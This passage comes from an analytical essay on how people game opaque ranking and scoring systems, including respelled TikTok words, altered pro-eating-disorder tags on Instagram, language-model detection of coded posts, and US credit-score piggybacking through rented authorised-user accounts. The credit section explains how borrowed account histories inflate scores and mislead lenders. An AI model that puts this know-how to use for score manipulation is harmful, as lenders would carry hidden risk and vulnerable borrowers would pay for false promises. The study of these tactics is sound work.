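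Journalists at German public broadcasters ran the clearest test in March 2022. They tried 100 words or combinations of words on TikTok from different accounts, and 19 failed to appear in at least three attempts, according to Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022). DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) reports that the people who posted the words could still see them but others couldn't. The blocked words included "gay", "queer" and the name of the Chinese tennis player Peng Shuai. TikTok acknowledged mistakes and confirmed that it filtered comments automatically, according to Basic Tutorials' *TikTok uses word filters in Germany to suppress certain comments*. It unblocked some of the words after the journalists asked about them.

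This is strong evidence that people who disguised "gay" in German comments had good reason to. It doesn't show that TikTok also held back videos containing these words, or that it penalised the many other words that creators avoid. Most of the 100 words passed, even though the journalists presumably chose words they suspected TikTok would block.

Some word blocking certainly continues. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) shows a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returned no results. But most creators worry about hidden videos, which are different from blocked searches. Researchers could test for hidden videos by posting pairs that differ in one word, from many accounts, and comparing how many people see each version. They would need many pairs because view counts vary so much.

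On Douyin, the evidence points more towards mistaken beliefs. A vice president of the company said its language restrictions apply only to online sales, and dismissed the circulating lists of "sensitive words" as rumours. Because of one supposed rule, people write "rice" when they mean money. Douyin also says it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. The company has an interest in making both claims, but if they are true, altering words achieves nothing, because the plain words are allowed outside online sales and Douyin could still moderate the altered ones.

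Chinese creators can also run their text through commercial tools that warn of risky words. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran the captions through two of these tools. They flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, but raised about 4,000 flags for words that creators had left alone. This shows how little agreement there is about which words are risky, even among people who make a living from guessing. It can't show which words Douyin penalises, because neither tool is Douyin's own system and the tools' makers may exaggerate the danger to make their products seem useful.

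Zhao blames a lack of trust. A creator who has seen others punished, or whose own views have dropped for no clear reason, won't be persuaded by a company's assurance. Respelling a word takes a few seconds and losing a video's audience can cost money, so it makes sense to keep respelling words even if the danger is probably imaginary.

### What happened when Instagram banned tags

People also use these tactics to spread material that can hurt others. When Instagram blocked tags used by communities that promote eating disorders, members switched to altered spellings. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports on a study by Chancellor and colleagues, which found that self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide came up more often in posts with the altered tags than in those of the larger community. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues examined more than two million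 Instagram posts in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) and found that spelling variation in these communities had become more frequent over time.

This evidence doesn't fully support the claim in Georgia Tech's full headline that banning words "makes it worse". The most committed members may have been the most willing to learn a new spelling, so their posts would have been darker than average with or without a ban. A ban may also have kept some people from finding the material, and those people wouldn't show up among the posts. But the ban didn't close the communities down, and it left Instagram with many more spellings to track.

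Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags while showing them links to organisations that can help, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box. People then have less reason to invent a new spelling, and the operator still knows where to offer help.

### Whether language models can read coded posts

A word list can miss a word when somebody changes a letter, but a language model may still recognise it from context. Firoozfar and colleagues tested this on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, mostly from 2026. They deliberately included many posts with words common in algospeak. Two trained annotators read every post and judged that 45% contained coded language.

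Three language models then did the same task, first with a few examples and then with a guide to 11 ways of disguising meaning. The researchers repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps that another team had labelled. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a post was coded.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts, no guide | 78.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
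| English posts, with guide | 84.3% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Chinese reviews, no guide | 58.3% | 71.9% | 54.9% |
| Chinese reviews, with guide | 70.0% | 80.7% | 62.9% |

Older kinds of classifier scored at most 68% on the English posts. The Chinese results are much weaker. Without the guide, DeepSeek V4 did only slightly better than a program that always answered "not coded", which would have been right 51% of the time.

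The guide helped partly by making the models more likely to flag posts, whether or not they were coded. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 caught about 60% of the coded English posts without the guide and 77% with it, but the share of plain posts it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 7% to 10%. When it had to identify the coded words themselves, it found 62% of them with the guide, and about 30% of the expressions it marked weren't coded.

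A false alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem on a real platform, where coded posts are presumably much rarer than in this sample. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were coded, GPT-5.4 would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, so more than 90% of its flags would be mistakes. The false alarm rate might be lower in practice, because many of the plain posts in the test contained words that made them easy to mistake for coded ones. Newer models may also do better. But Firoozfar and colleagues are right that detection like this shouldn't trigger automatic penalties.

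*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded Chinese reviews and found that none was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most but raised more false alarms, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right most often when it flagged something. Operators can also train a model to recognize disguised wording, as Alibaba's security researchers did in *Yuvion LLM* (2026).

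Even a perfect detector of coded language couldn't determine from the disguise alone why someone used it. A teenager asking about contraception and a person promoting self-harm may respell words in the same way. If the operator penalises every disguised post, it punishes the teenager for avoiding the plain word as well as for using it. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using the software to work out what a post means, then having separate models or human reviewers judge its intent, target and likely harm.

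The operator can make that job easier if it stops penalising plain words in lawful posts and tells people when and why it has limited a post. Someone who can safely write "gay" or "harassment" has less reason to disguise the word, so a larger share of the remaining disguised posts would come from people with something to hide. Some would still come from people who just like the joke, as with "le dollar bean".

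## How borrowers raise credit scores with other people's records

A borrower can't edit her own credit file the way a TikTok creator can respell a word before posting it. Lenders send the records to companies called credit bureaus, which store them. In the United States, though, she can get someone else's good record added to her file without anyone lying.

### What a credit score predicts

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. The best-known US score, Fair Isaac's FICO, runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. The credit bureaus' scores use recent repayment history and leave out race, age, income and location (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

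Commercial scorers keep their formulas secret, but staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built a score by imitating the industry's methods. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how it works. The staff started with a national sample of credit records from June 2003, which the credit bureau TransUnion had condensed into 312 measures, such as the age of a person's oldest account. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on an account by the end of 2004 counted as "bad", and anyone who kept up with payments counted as "good". The staff excluded unclear cases when fitting the formula. A program then chose the measures that best separated the two groups and calculated how many points each was worth.

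The score is calculated with one of three formulas. The first is for people with no more than two accounts, whose files the industry calls thin. The second is for people with more accounts and a serious problem on record, such as a bankruptcy, and the third is for everyone else. The final score is a percentile, so a quarter of people score 25 or less. One point corresponds to roughly five FICO points.

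A formula built this way rewards whatever went along with repayment in the past, whether or not it helps anyone repay. According to *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026), scores fall when someone opens or closes several accounts in quick succession, because people who did so in the past defaulted more often. Buy-now-pay-later firms let shoppers split a purchase into a few payments, so their loans close soon after they open. Scoring models treat these loans like any other unsecured personal loan, and the firms fear that reporting them would lower their customers' scores and reduce demand. They therefore don't report many of these loans to the credit bureaus, so customers who repay on time get no benefit, and their files can be misleading even before they try to change them.

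### Why somebody else's account counts

An authorised user is someone who may use another person's credit card account but has no legal duty to pay the bill. In the 1970s, women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders had reported their joint accounts under their husbands' names alone. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve implemented it the next year with a rule called Regulation B.

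Under Regulation B, a lender that reports an account to the credit bureaus must report it for a spouse who is an authorised user as well as for the account holder. A lender that uses credit history to judge an applicant must also consider such accounts when it has the information. The Federal Reserve reasoned that some states hold one spouse liable for the other's debts, and that a spouse who uses a card often helps make the payments.

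The rule allows lenders to report all authorised users without marking which ones are spouses, and in practice they do. A scorer can see that someone is an authorised user, but not whether the account belongs to her husband, her mother or a stranger. If it ignored all such accounts, it would also ignore the spouses' accounts that lenders have to consider. FICO therefore traditionally gave authorised-user accounts the same weight as a person's own.

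The trick also depends on the bureaus showing an account's whole history in an authorised user's file, however recently she joined the account. Suppose a 19-year-old has one credit card, which she opened a year ago. Her mother adds her to a card that is 21 years old and has never had a late payment. The average age of the accounts in the daughter's file rises from one year to 11.

A card's problems can also affect the authorised user. LendingTree, a loan comparison site, examined about 5,000 credit reports of people with scores from 620 to 659 and found that becoming an authorised user didn't guarantee a higher score. One factor is utilisation, the share of a credit limit in use. In LendingTree's data, people whose utilisation rose in the three months after they joined a card had joined cards with an average utilisation of 52.6% at the time, compared with 29.2% for people whose utilisation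 fell.

### How much a borrowed account can add

Avery and colleagues had about 300,000 credit records, of which 232,467 contained enough information to score. Of the people with scorable records, 35% were authorised users on somebody else's account. The share was 54% among married women, 43% among married men and 20% among people under 30. When the researchers removed these accounts and recalculated the scores with the same formula, they found that the accounts had added half a point on average, and the median change was zero. People with thin credit files, or whose own oldest account was less than two years old, had gained about five points, or 25 on the FICO scale.

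Most authorised users already had plenty of accounts of their own, and the accounts they joined were often of similar quality. Someone trying to raise her score can look for a much better account. To estimate what she could gain, Avery and colleagues added an imaginary card to every file and recalculated everyone's score. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. The table shows the results for some groups, with FICO equivalents calculated at five points to one. "Subprime" is the industry's name for the riskiest borrowers.

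| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Rough gain in FICO points | Subprime borrowers who left that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 | 28% |
| Own oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 112 | 43% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 97 | 50% |
| Two or more late payments in two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 29 | 8% |

The trick works best for people with very little in their credit files. One perfect account can dominate a file that has only one or two others, but it can't erase missed payments. About 1% of people saw their scores fall, mainly because the extra account took them over the limit for a thin file and moved them to the formula for people with serious credit problems.

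These gains are close to the most that one account could produce, since the imaginary card was older and had a higher limit than most real ones. But everyone in the sample had at least one account of their own, so the figures leave out people who had no score until they joined somebody else's account, and these people may gain the most. The figures also don't show how many people piggyback on purpose, because a credit file looks the same whether or not it was deliberate.

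### Why FICO kept the accounts but reduced their weight

The simplest defence would be to ignore authorised-user accounts. Avery and colleagues tested this by refitting the Federal Reserve's formulas without them and checking how well each version predicted repayment on accounts that people opened in the next six months. One of their measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It is the percentage of bad borrowers who score below a cut-off minus the percentage of good borrowers who do, at the cut-off where that difference is largest. A KS of 100 means that the score separates the two groups perfectly, and zero means that it doesn't separate them at all.

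Keeping the authorised-user accounts gave a small and uneven advantage overall. The statistic was 57.1 with them and 57.0 without them. For thin files, removing them lowered it more, from 42.7 to 40.2. An authorised user may depend on the account holder for money or manage the household's bills, so the account can help predict how she will handle her own debts. But among people with three to five accounts of their own, the version without authorised-user accounts did better, at 53.6 against 51.6.

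The data also come from 2003, before companies that rent out accounts began to appear in 2007. Most authorised users then were presumably relatives or employees of the account holder. The test gives a scorer some reason to keep counting family accounts, but it can't show how useful rented accounts are for scoring.

Fair Isaac kept authorised-user accounts in its scores but gave them less weight. Duque-Ribeiro, the executive in charge of the company's scores, writes in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that it redesigned its FICO 8 model to protect lenders from rented accounts. VantageScore, a rival score, left out all authorised-user accounts at the time of the Federal Reserve study. Björkegren and colleagues recommend giving less weight to behaviour that is easily manipulated, as Fair Isaac did.

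A lower weight also affects the people Regulation B was meant to help. A wife who pays the household's bills from her husband's account benefits less because strangers have rented accounts like his. The average harm is probably small now, because married women in the sample had almost as many accounts of their own as married men (16.69 versus 16.72). But a woman with little credit in her own name could lose several points.

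A more precise remedy would be for lenders to report when each authorised user joined an account, so that scorers could count only the account's history after that date. The 19-year-old would then gain nothing from payments made before she joined, and a spouse who had shared an account for ten years would keep ten years of history. Lenders could also mark which users are spouses. Either change would need lenders' cooperation, whereas Fair Isaac could reduce the weight of authorised-user accounts without it.

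### Young borrowers with a family head start

Young people gain most because their credit files are short, and more of them now use their relatives' accounts. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined 16 years of credit data and called the result "nepo credit". The personal finance site Money (2026) reports that about 16% of 21-year-olds are authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010. Young adults on a family member's card scored about 30 points higher than others their age, and the gain ranged from 22 to 42 points depending on how long they had been on the card. This is close to the roughly 25 points that Avery and colleagues found for people with short files two decades earlier, so giving these accounts less weight has not removed the advantage.

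The extra points led to more credit. Authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get approval for a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers roughly estimated that a credit score 30 points higher would save a borrower $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000, and about $340 on a five-year car loan of $25,000.

These borrowers were also riskier than their scores implied. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had the same initial score without this help. For those who had received the longest credit histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Their scores tended to fall within a few years to a level that better matched their risk, but by then they might already have the loan.

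Authorised-user accounts can both improve prediction slightly, as one study found, and mislead lenders, as the other found, if they carry some information but the score gives them too much weight. Suppose that 10% of people who score 650 fall seriously behind, compared with 8% of those who score 680. A parent's card lifts a group of young borrowers from 650 to 680, and 8.65% of them fall seriously behind. They did better than other people at 650, so the card was good evidence about them, but it justified a rise of only about 20 points. If the rates at 650 and 680 had been 8.65% and 8%, the card would have justified no rise at all. We can therefore conclude from the gap of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points that the score gives these accounts too much weight, but we can't tell by how much.

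### Whether family help is gaming

A spouse who manages an account isn't gaming the score by having it on her file, because the record shows how she handles debt. Parents may also give a teenager a card so that she learns to use credit while they can still watch her spending. If she becomes a more reliable borrower, that is improvement. It is harder to say whether a child is gaming the score if she joins a parent's account at 13, never uses the card and turns 18 with five years of perfect payments on her file.

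One defence of this is that parents' records do predict their children's. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca et al., 2025) estimates that childhood exposure to a place explains around half of the differences in delinquency between people from different hometowns. Growing up where others repay their debts helps people repay their own, even if they don't go on to earn more. Jamie Fogel, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that parents' credit scores are "extremely predictive" of their children's repayment.

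But adding the daughter to her mother's card didn't change her upbringing. If two sisters are equally likely to repay and only one is on the card, her score is 30 points higher even though the two don't differ in any way that matters to a lender. This is gaming by the definition used here, even if the mother only wanted to help and broke no rule.

A scorer could treat the sisters equally by using the records of every applicant's parents, but this would openly punish people for having poor parents, who already have lower scores on average. The Harvard Gazette reports that at 25, Americans whose parents were in the bottom fifth of earners have an average score of 615, compared with 725 for those whose parents were in the top fifth.

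Card companies and credit bureaus know about the practice. *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?*, a guide from the credit bureau Experian, says that card owners can often add anyone, including minor children. It is hard to blame families for using a method that the operators describe to them. Borrowing a relative's record is also a common way to start a credit history. According to *Becoming Credit Visible*, a study by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, 9.6% of people first got a credit record by becoming an authorised user, and about 15% opened their first account with a co-borrower.

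The people with most reason to object are those whose parents have no good account to share. Avery and colleagues found authorised-user accounts in 39.5% of white people's files and 19.9% of Black people's. These accounts explained little of the difference in average scores between groups, but the sample covered all ages and most people in it had long files, whereas the accounts matter more when a file is new. *Born to be Subprime*, by Bach, Campa and colleagues, finds that inheriting a parent's credit history raises a young person's first score, and that first scores are very persistent and have lasting effects on outcomes such as having a mortgage. This seems to conflict with the finding that "nepo" scores drift down, but both can be true if the scores lose only part of their initial advantage.

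### Renting an account from a stranger

When a stranger rents out an account, it loses the family connection that made it informative. Companies began arranging these rentals in 2007. A customer typically paid $1,000 to $2,000, and the account's owner could earn about $200 a month. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so she couldn't spend the owner's money. The owner still took a risk, because an authorised user who got a card directly from the lender could legally run up charges.

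Brokers often promised more than the method could deliver. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against BoostMyScore, a Colorado company that charged between $325 and $4,000. According to the complaint, the company promised that scores would rise by 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks.

In the Federal Reserve simulation, people with less than two years of credit history gained an average of 112 FICO points when they joined a nearly ideal account, under a score that gave such accounts full weight. People with two or more recent late payments gained about 29. A broker could therefore find a few customers for whom the promise was roughly true, and use them to sell the service to people with bad records, for whom it would almost never be true.

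Fair Isaac reached a similar conclusion in another case, involving RCA Credit Services, which had claimed that piggybacking would invariably lift FICO scores into the 700s. A Fair Isaac scientist told the court that in the company's simulations, adding a good account to a low-scoring file rarely did this in a short time. Duque-Ribeiro reports that the court ruled against RCA on all seven counts. Fair Isaac has an interest in making its score look hard to game, but the Federal Reserve's figures support its conclusion. Even with the imaginary 1987 card, only 0.7% of subprime borrowers reached the "prime" category.

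BoostMyScore and its owner agreed to a settlement that bans them from selling authorised-user access to other people's credit and from charging for credit repair in advance, which was already illegal. It also orders them to pay $6,630,678, but they couldn't afford that, so the FTC agreed to suspend the rest once they had paid $64,863, about 1%. The ban applies only to these defendants, and the charges concerned false promises and illegal fees, so another broker that made no promises and charged afterwards would be harder to pursue on those charges.

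If 30 more points really save $13,265 on a mortgage, spending $2,000 to get them looks like a good investment, though a buyer has to find out for herself whether it works for her. If it does, the lender takes on extra risk without knowing it.

### Telling borrowers their score

Borrowers can also raise their scores by paying on time, and a simple message can encourage them to do so. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Those who received messages telling them that they could look up their FICO score went on to make fewer late payments, and their scores rose.

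Late payments are very close to what the score is meant to predict, so the higher scores reflected a real change. One reason may be that some people learned their scores were lower than they thought. In a survey, those who got the messages were less likely to overestimate their score. The messages may also have worked partly as reminders to pay.

In the Kenyan phone experiment, by contrast, disclosure made the app less accurate. One difference is that the student borrowers learned their scores but not the formula, but the bigger one is probably what each group could do to improve their results. The Kenyan participants could only change how they used their phones. The obvious way for student borrowers to raise their scores is to pay their bills, which is also what the lender wants.

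### Loans that exist to build a score

Other products are meant to build a good record from scratch. With a typical credit-builder loan, the lender holds the money in a locked account while the customer makes monthly payments, reports those payments to the credit bureaus, and releases the money at the end. This seems like an honest way to raise a score, since the customer has to pay on time.

Burke, Jamison and colleagues tested a credit-builder loan in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*. They couldn't force anyone to borrow, so they encouraged a randomly chosen group to take the loan and compared that group with the rest. On average the loan had no effect on scores, but according to a summary of the paper, people who already had loans "fare worse" and those without "fare better". For many people trying to look more reliable, even a small extra monthly payment was too much, and they fell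 behind on debts they already had.

A simple comparison would have made the loan look good, because people who took it later improved their scores more than people who didn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that borrowers who choose the loan gain 20 points over the next year and those who decline it gain 5. A company could advertise the 15-point difference. But the loan had no effect if the borrowers who chose it would have gained 20 points anyway, perhaps because they had just decided to sort out their finances.

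Choosing to take the loan was therefore a sign that a person's finances were about to improve. But Burke and colleagues also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the loan made the score worse at predicting default in certain cases, possibly because scorers treat the payments as if they were on an ordinary loan when the customer is really paying for her own savings. They recommend changing how the bureaus categorise these loans and which customers' needs providers design them to meet. Providers could start by steering away people who are already struggling with other loans.

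### When a low score causes a default

A low credit score can also help cause the missed payments it predicts. A lender that sees the score may refuse a loan or charge more for it, which leaves the borrower with less money to pay her other debts. This effect, an example of performative prediction, is hard to measure because people with low scores differ from other people in many ways.

In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) found a way to test whether a lower credit score itself makes people more likely to default. When someone applies for credit, the lender's check on her file leaves a record called an inquiry, which can lower her score. One scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. If two people each apply for two loans, one waiting 14 days between applications and the other 15, their files contain the same information, but the second person has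 one more counted inquiry and so a lower score. If people just over the 14-day limit default more often than people just within it, the lower score is the likely cause.

An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It raised the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier serious problems on file, but made no difference among people with clean records. That is a large effect for five points, and it may come mostly from a minority whose scores fell below some lender's cut-off as a result.

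Duarte and Fonseca calculate that for people with earlier problems, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. If low scorers in this group defaulted ten percentage points more often than high scorers, the scores themselves would cause at least 1.3 of those points.

This complicates the case against piggybacking. If a lower score makes some people default, a higher one might prevent some of those defaults, even if it comes from someone else's account. But the people this could help have serious problems on file, and a borrowed account usually does little for their scores. The young authorised users who gain most tend to have short files with few problems, and higher scores didn't reduce defaults among people with clean records.

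Companies may not want to remove the self-fulfilling part of their scores. Duarte and Fonseca show that this depends on how a company judges its score. As an invented example, suppose a score sorts 200 people into two equal groups and correctly forecasts the default rate in each. In the first column of the table, a low score has no effect on anyone, while in the second it makes five more people default. The forecast error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as one and repayment as zero.

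| | Score has no effect | Low score causes five defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among 100 low scorers | 20 | 25 |
| Defaults among 100 high scorers | 10 | 10 |
| Average forecast error (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| KS statistic (higher is better) | 19.6 | 26.0 |

The five extra defaults make individual outcomes harder to forecast, because a group in which a quarter of people default is less predictable than one in which a fifth do. A company that wanted accurate forecasts would therefore try to prevent them. But they also widen the gap between the two groups, so a company that judges its score by the KS statistic, which measures how well the score separates defaulters from everyone else, gets a better result when five people who would have repaid their debts default.

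## How users work out the rules and pass on tricks

Fair Isaac doesn't publish its credit scoring formula, but many borrowers know that being added to someone's old account with no late payments can raise their score. People learn hidden rules by trying things, comparing results with others, reading what the operator says about its system, and sometimes paying for advice. How well this works depends mostly on how quickly and clearly they find out whether a trick succeeded.

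### Why one success proves so little

A caller who presses zero soon knows whether it worked, but a video creator has to judge from view counts that also fluctuate for other reasons. Suppose three in ten of a creator's videos do well, no matter when she posts them. A hundred creators like her hear a false tip that posting at six in the evening helps, and each tries it once. Thirty have a video that does well. If each of the thirty persuades ten more people to try it, another 90 succeed. Now 120 people can honestly say the trick worked for them, and the 280 for whom it failed have less reason to mention it. Many people also try a trick just after a bad week, when the next week would probably have been better anyway.

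Delays also make it harder to tell what caused a result. If a change takes two weeks to affect a creator's view count, she may have altered her titles and thumbnails in the meantime, and may credit whichever she altered last.

A careful creator could test the trick properly, but it would take her years. Suppose that posting at six raised the share of videos that do well from 30% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 350 videos posted at six and 350 posted at other times. At one video a week, that would take more than 13 years. A hundred creators could do it in seven weeks if they chose their posting times at random and reported their failures as well as successes.

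### What people believe about feeds

Most users don't run tests like this, so they rely on folk theories. Eslami and colleagues found several among Facebook users. One was that a post's reach depends on its overall popularity. They named another the Eye of Providence because it treats Facebook as an all-seeing god. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) found similar ideas among YouTube viewers, who thought their recommendations depended on their comments, their subscriptions, when and where they watched, and the work of psychologists. The paper compares these ideas with "operational theories", or beliefs about the particular things a system takes into account, which DeVito and colleagues found.

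People act on these theories. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) describes earlier research in which Facebook users made concrete plans based on theirs. When researchers showed users more of how the feed worked, the users came up with several theories and could compare them. The paper also describes a study in which people became more satisfied with their news feed when they had controls that did nothing. Users' confidence that they have learned to steer a system is therefore weak evidence that they have.

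Operators could remove much of the guesswork. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a feed can personalise posts and filter out harmful content while being about as easy to understand as a chronological one. But operators often fear that clear instructions would help people game the system, and a modern recommendation system may be hard to explain even when they want to.

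YouTube officially advises creators to make videos that audiences like and not to worry about the algorithm, but creators look for more specific advice. In a 2016 Twitter exchange, one vlogger reassured another that, according to YouTube's "playbook", the algorithm rewarded people who uploaded 15 minutes of video a week. Anyone who followed them could pick this up as a fact about YouTube without seeing the playbook.

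### Algorithmic gossip

Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, quotes that exchange as an example of how creators build theories together. She uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and strategies that creators share in private messages, Facebook groups and public posts. She followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers online and at events for three years, and interviewed ten beauty and lifestyle vloggers and nine people who worked in the industry, such as talent agents.

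Vloggers can use gossip to find out whether a problem is affecting only them. One vlogger, Astrid, said that she and her friends would ask each other, "are you having a terrible week too?" If each of five friends has a bad week one time in five, all five would have one together by chance only once in 3,125 weeks. When it happens, something they share has probably changed. That could be YouTube's algorithm, but the cause could also be a public holiday.

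Some creators ask their audience for evidence. When vloggers suspected in 2018 that YouTube had stopped showing subscribers every new video, Carly Rowena polled her Instagram followers on whether one of her videos had appeared for them. The previous year, Rachel Levin had asked her followers to send pictures of their subscription pages. She got 41 images, though some had nothing to do with her question. YouTube never confirmed a change, so evidence like this was about the best creators could get.

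Gossip is less reliable about causes. Many vloggers believe that YouTube's algorithm favours beauty content. Astrid mostly makes videos about books, but sometimes shows what is in her bag or gives a tour of her room, because such videos get five times as many views. The algorithm may favour them, or viewers may simply prefer them, and her view counts would be the same either way. The belief still affects what people make. Melanie, a successful beauty vlogger, chose the subject partly because friends told her it would do well on the site.

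Fans use similar methods to promote the stars they follow. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) studies communities in which millions of fans develop theories of how an algorithm works and act together to influence it. Groups this large could in principle overcome noise that a single creator can't, but they have no comparison group if everyone acts at once.

### Freelancers with a secret score

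*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) describes a case in which experience, usually an advantage in working out a system, helped surprisingly little. Rahman joined a site where clients hire freelancers, interviewed both groups, and read the company's messages and the site's discussion forums.

On one freelancing platform, a freelancer's rating used to depend on the scores clients gave her, with more weight on valuable projects. Nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the rating hardly helped clients to choose. The company replaced it with a score based on a secret formula, and far fewer people got top marks. Rahman's summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), reports that after finishing a project, some freelancers saw their score rise, some saw no change, and others saw it fall although they couldn't find anything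 that had gone wrong. People who thought they had worked out the formula had trouble confirming it, because the formula had changed or other freelancers had a different experience.

According to Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, Rahman was surprised that the best and most experienced freelancers weren't necessarily better at understanding the score. Highly rated freelancers who relied on the site for income tended to experiment if their score had recently dropped. Otherwise, they tended to limit what they did on the site to protect their score.

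The secrecy made the score harder to game, but it also cost the company money. Some freelancers who depended on the site and had lost points risked suspension by trying to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, and the company earned nothing from the work they moved. The theory of secret rules accounts for the operator's wrong decisions but not for the users who stop using the system.

People who can't work out a formula may still know what goes into it. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022) describes Rahman and Cameron's research on how gig workers protect their ratings. Some freelancers refused to start work unless the client promised five stars. Others offered a discount for a high rating, abandoned jobs that were going badly, or asked a satisfied client to split one project into several contracts. Suppose a freelancer has ten ratings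 that average 4.5. One more five-star rating raises her average to 4.55, but five from the same client, for five small contracts, raise it to 4.67. The site could stop this by weighting each rating by the value of the contract, so that splitting a project wouldn't give the client's ratings more total weight.

### Steering recommendations

All these accounts rely mainly on what people say they do. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) measured behaviour directly. The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or replay each song. The analysis covered 657 of them.

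Half the participants heard that they would get personal recommendations at the end. The other half heard only that the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, a third of the participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest got no such information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music couldn't explain differences between the groups.

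People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered clicked like or dislike on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time mattered. An operator looking only at these clicks might conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music, when the groups had only been told different things about the algorithm.

People who read the instructions about listening time used the like and dislike buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than those who got no information, even though the instructions didn't mention likes. This is some evidence that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped more songs within five seconds, and clicked more on controls that nobody had told them the algorithm would use. They seem to have spent the session giving the algorithm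 information, and to have enjoyed the music somewhat less as a result.

Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that people who expected recommendations responded more strongly to a description of the algorithm. They should have, if people respond to the description because they want better recommendations. Some participants may have been steering out of habit, as the researchers suggest, or just following a hint. The researchers also found only weak evidence that people who believed listening time mattered varied it more from song to song.

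In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they steered algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations, browsed in private mode, or kept separate accounts for different moods. The question gave examples of steering first, which probably encouraged people to say yes.

Listeners who ignore songs they like are gaming the system in an unusual way, because they and the operator both want good recommendations. The harm comes later, if the operator uses the clicks for another purpose or changes the algorithm, because listeners who avoided the like button have left a false record of dislikes.

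### Teaching an AI to be fair

People also change their behaviour when they think an AI will learn from it, even if they lose money as a result. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so someone who only wanted money would accept any offer above zero.

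In five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make offers. These participants were more likely than the others to reject offers that gave them less than a fair share, whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI themselves. They continued to do so when they played again later, after hearing that their answers would no longer train anything. So people can keep responding to a system in the same way out of habit after their reason for doing so is gone.

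A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), makes it less likely that this was a deliberate investment in better offers. This time the AI would learn how to respond to offers, and some participants would later make offers to it themselves. If one of them accepted $2 out of $10, she would get the $2 and also teach the AI to accept unfair offers, so she could keep $8 when it was her turn to propose. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Kool said of the earlier experiments that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

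An operator therefore can't predict how people will behave towards a learning system just by calculating what would benefit them most. The music listeners mostly behaved as if they wanted better recommendations, but the ultimatum players taught the AI in a way that cost them money.

### Whether people exploit machines more readily

Someone who wouldn't take advantage of a person may be willing to take advantage of software. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* by repeating an American experiment in Japan, with about 600 participants in each country.

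Some participants played a trust game for small sums. The first player can stop the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player to choose the outcome. The second player can give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Other participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. Each participant played one game, once, with either a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

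| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
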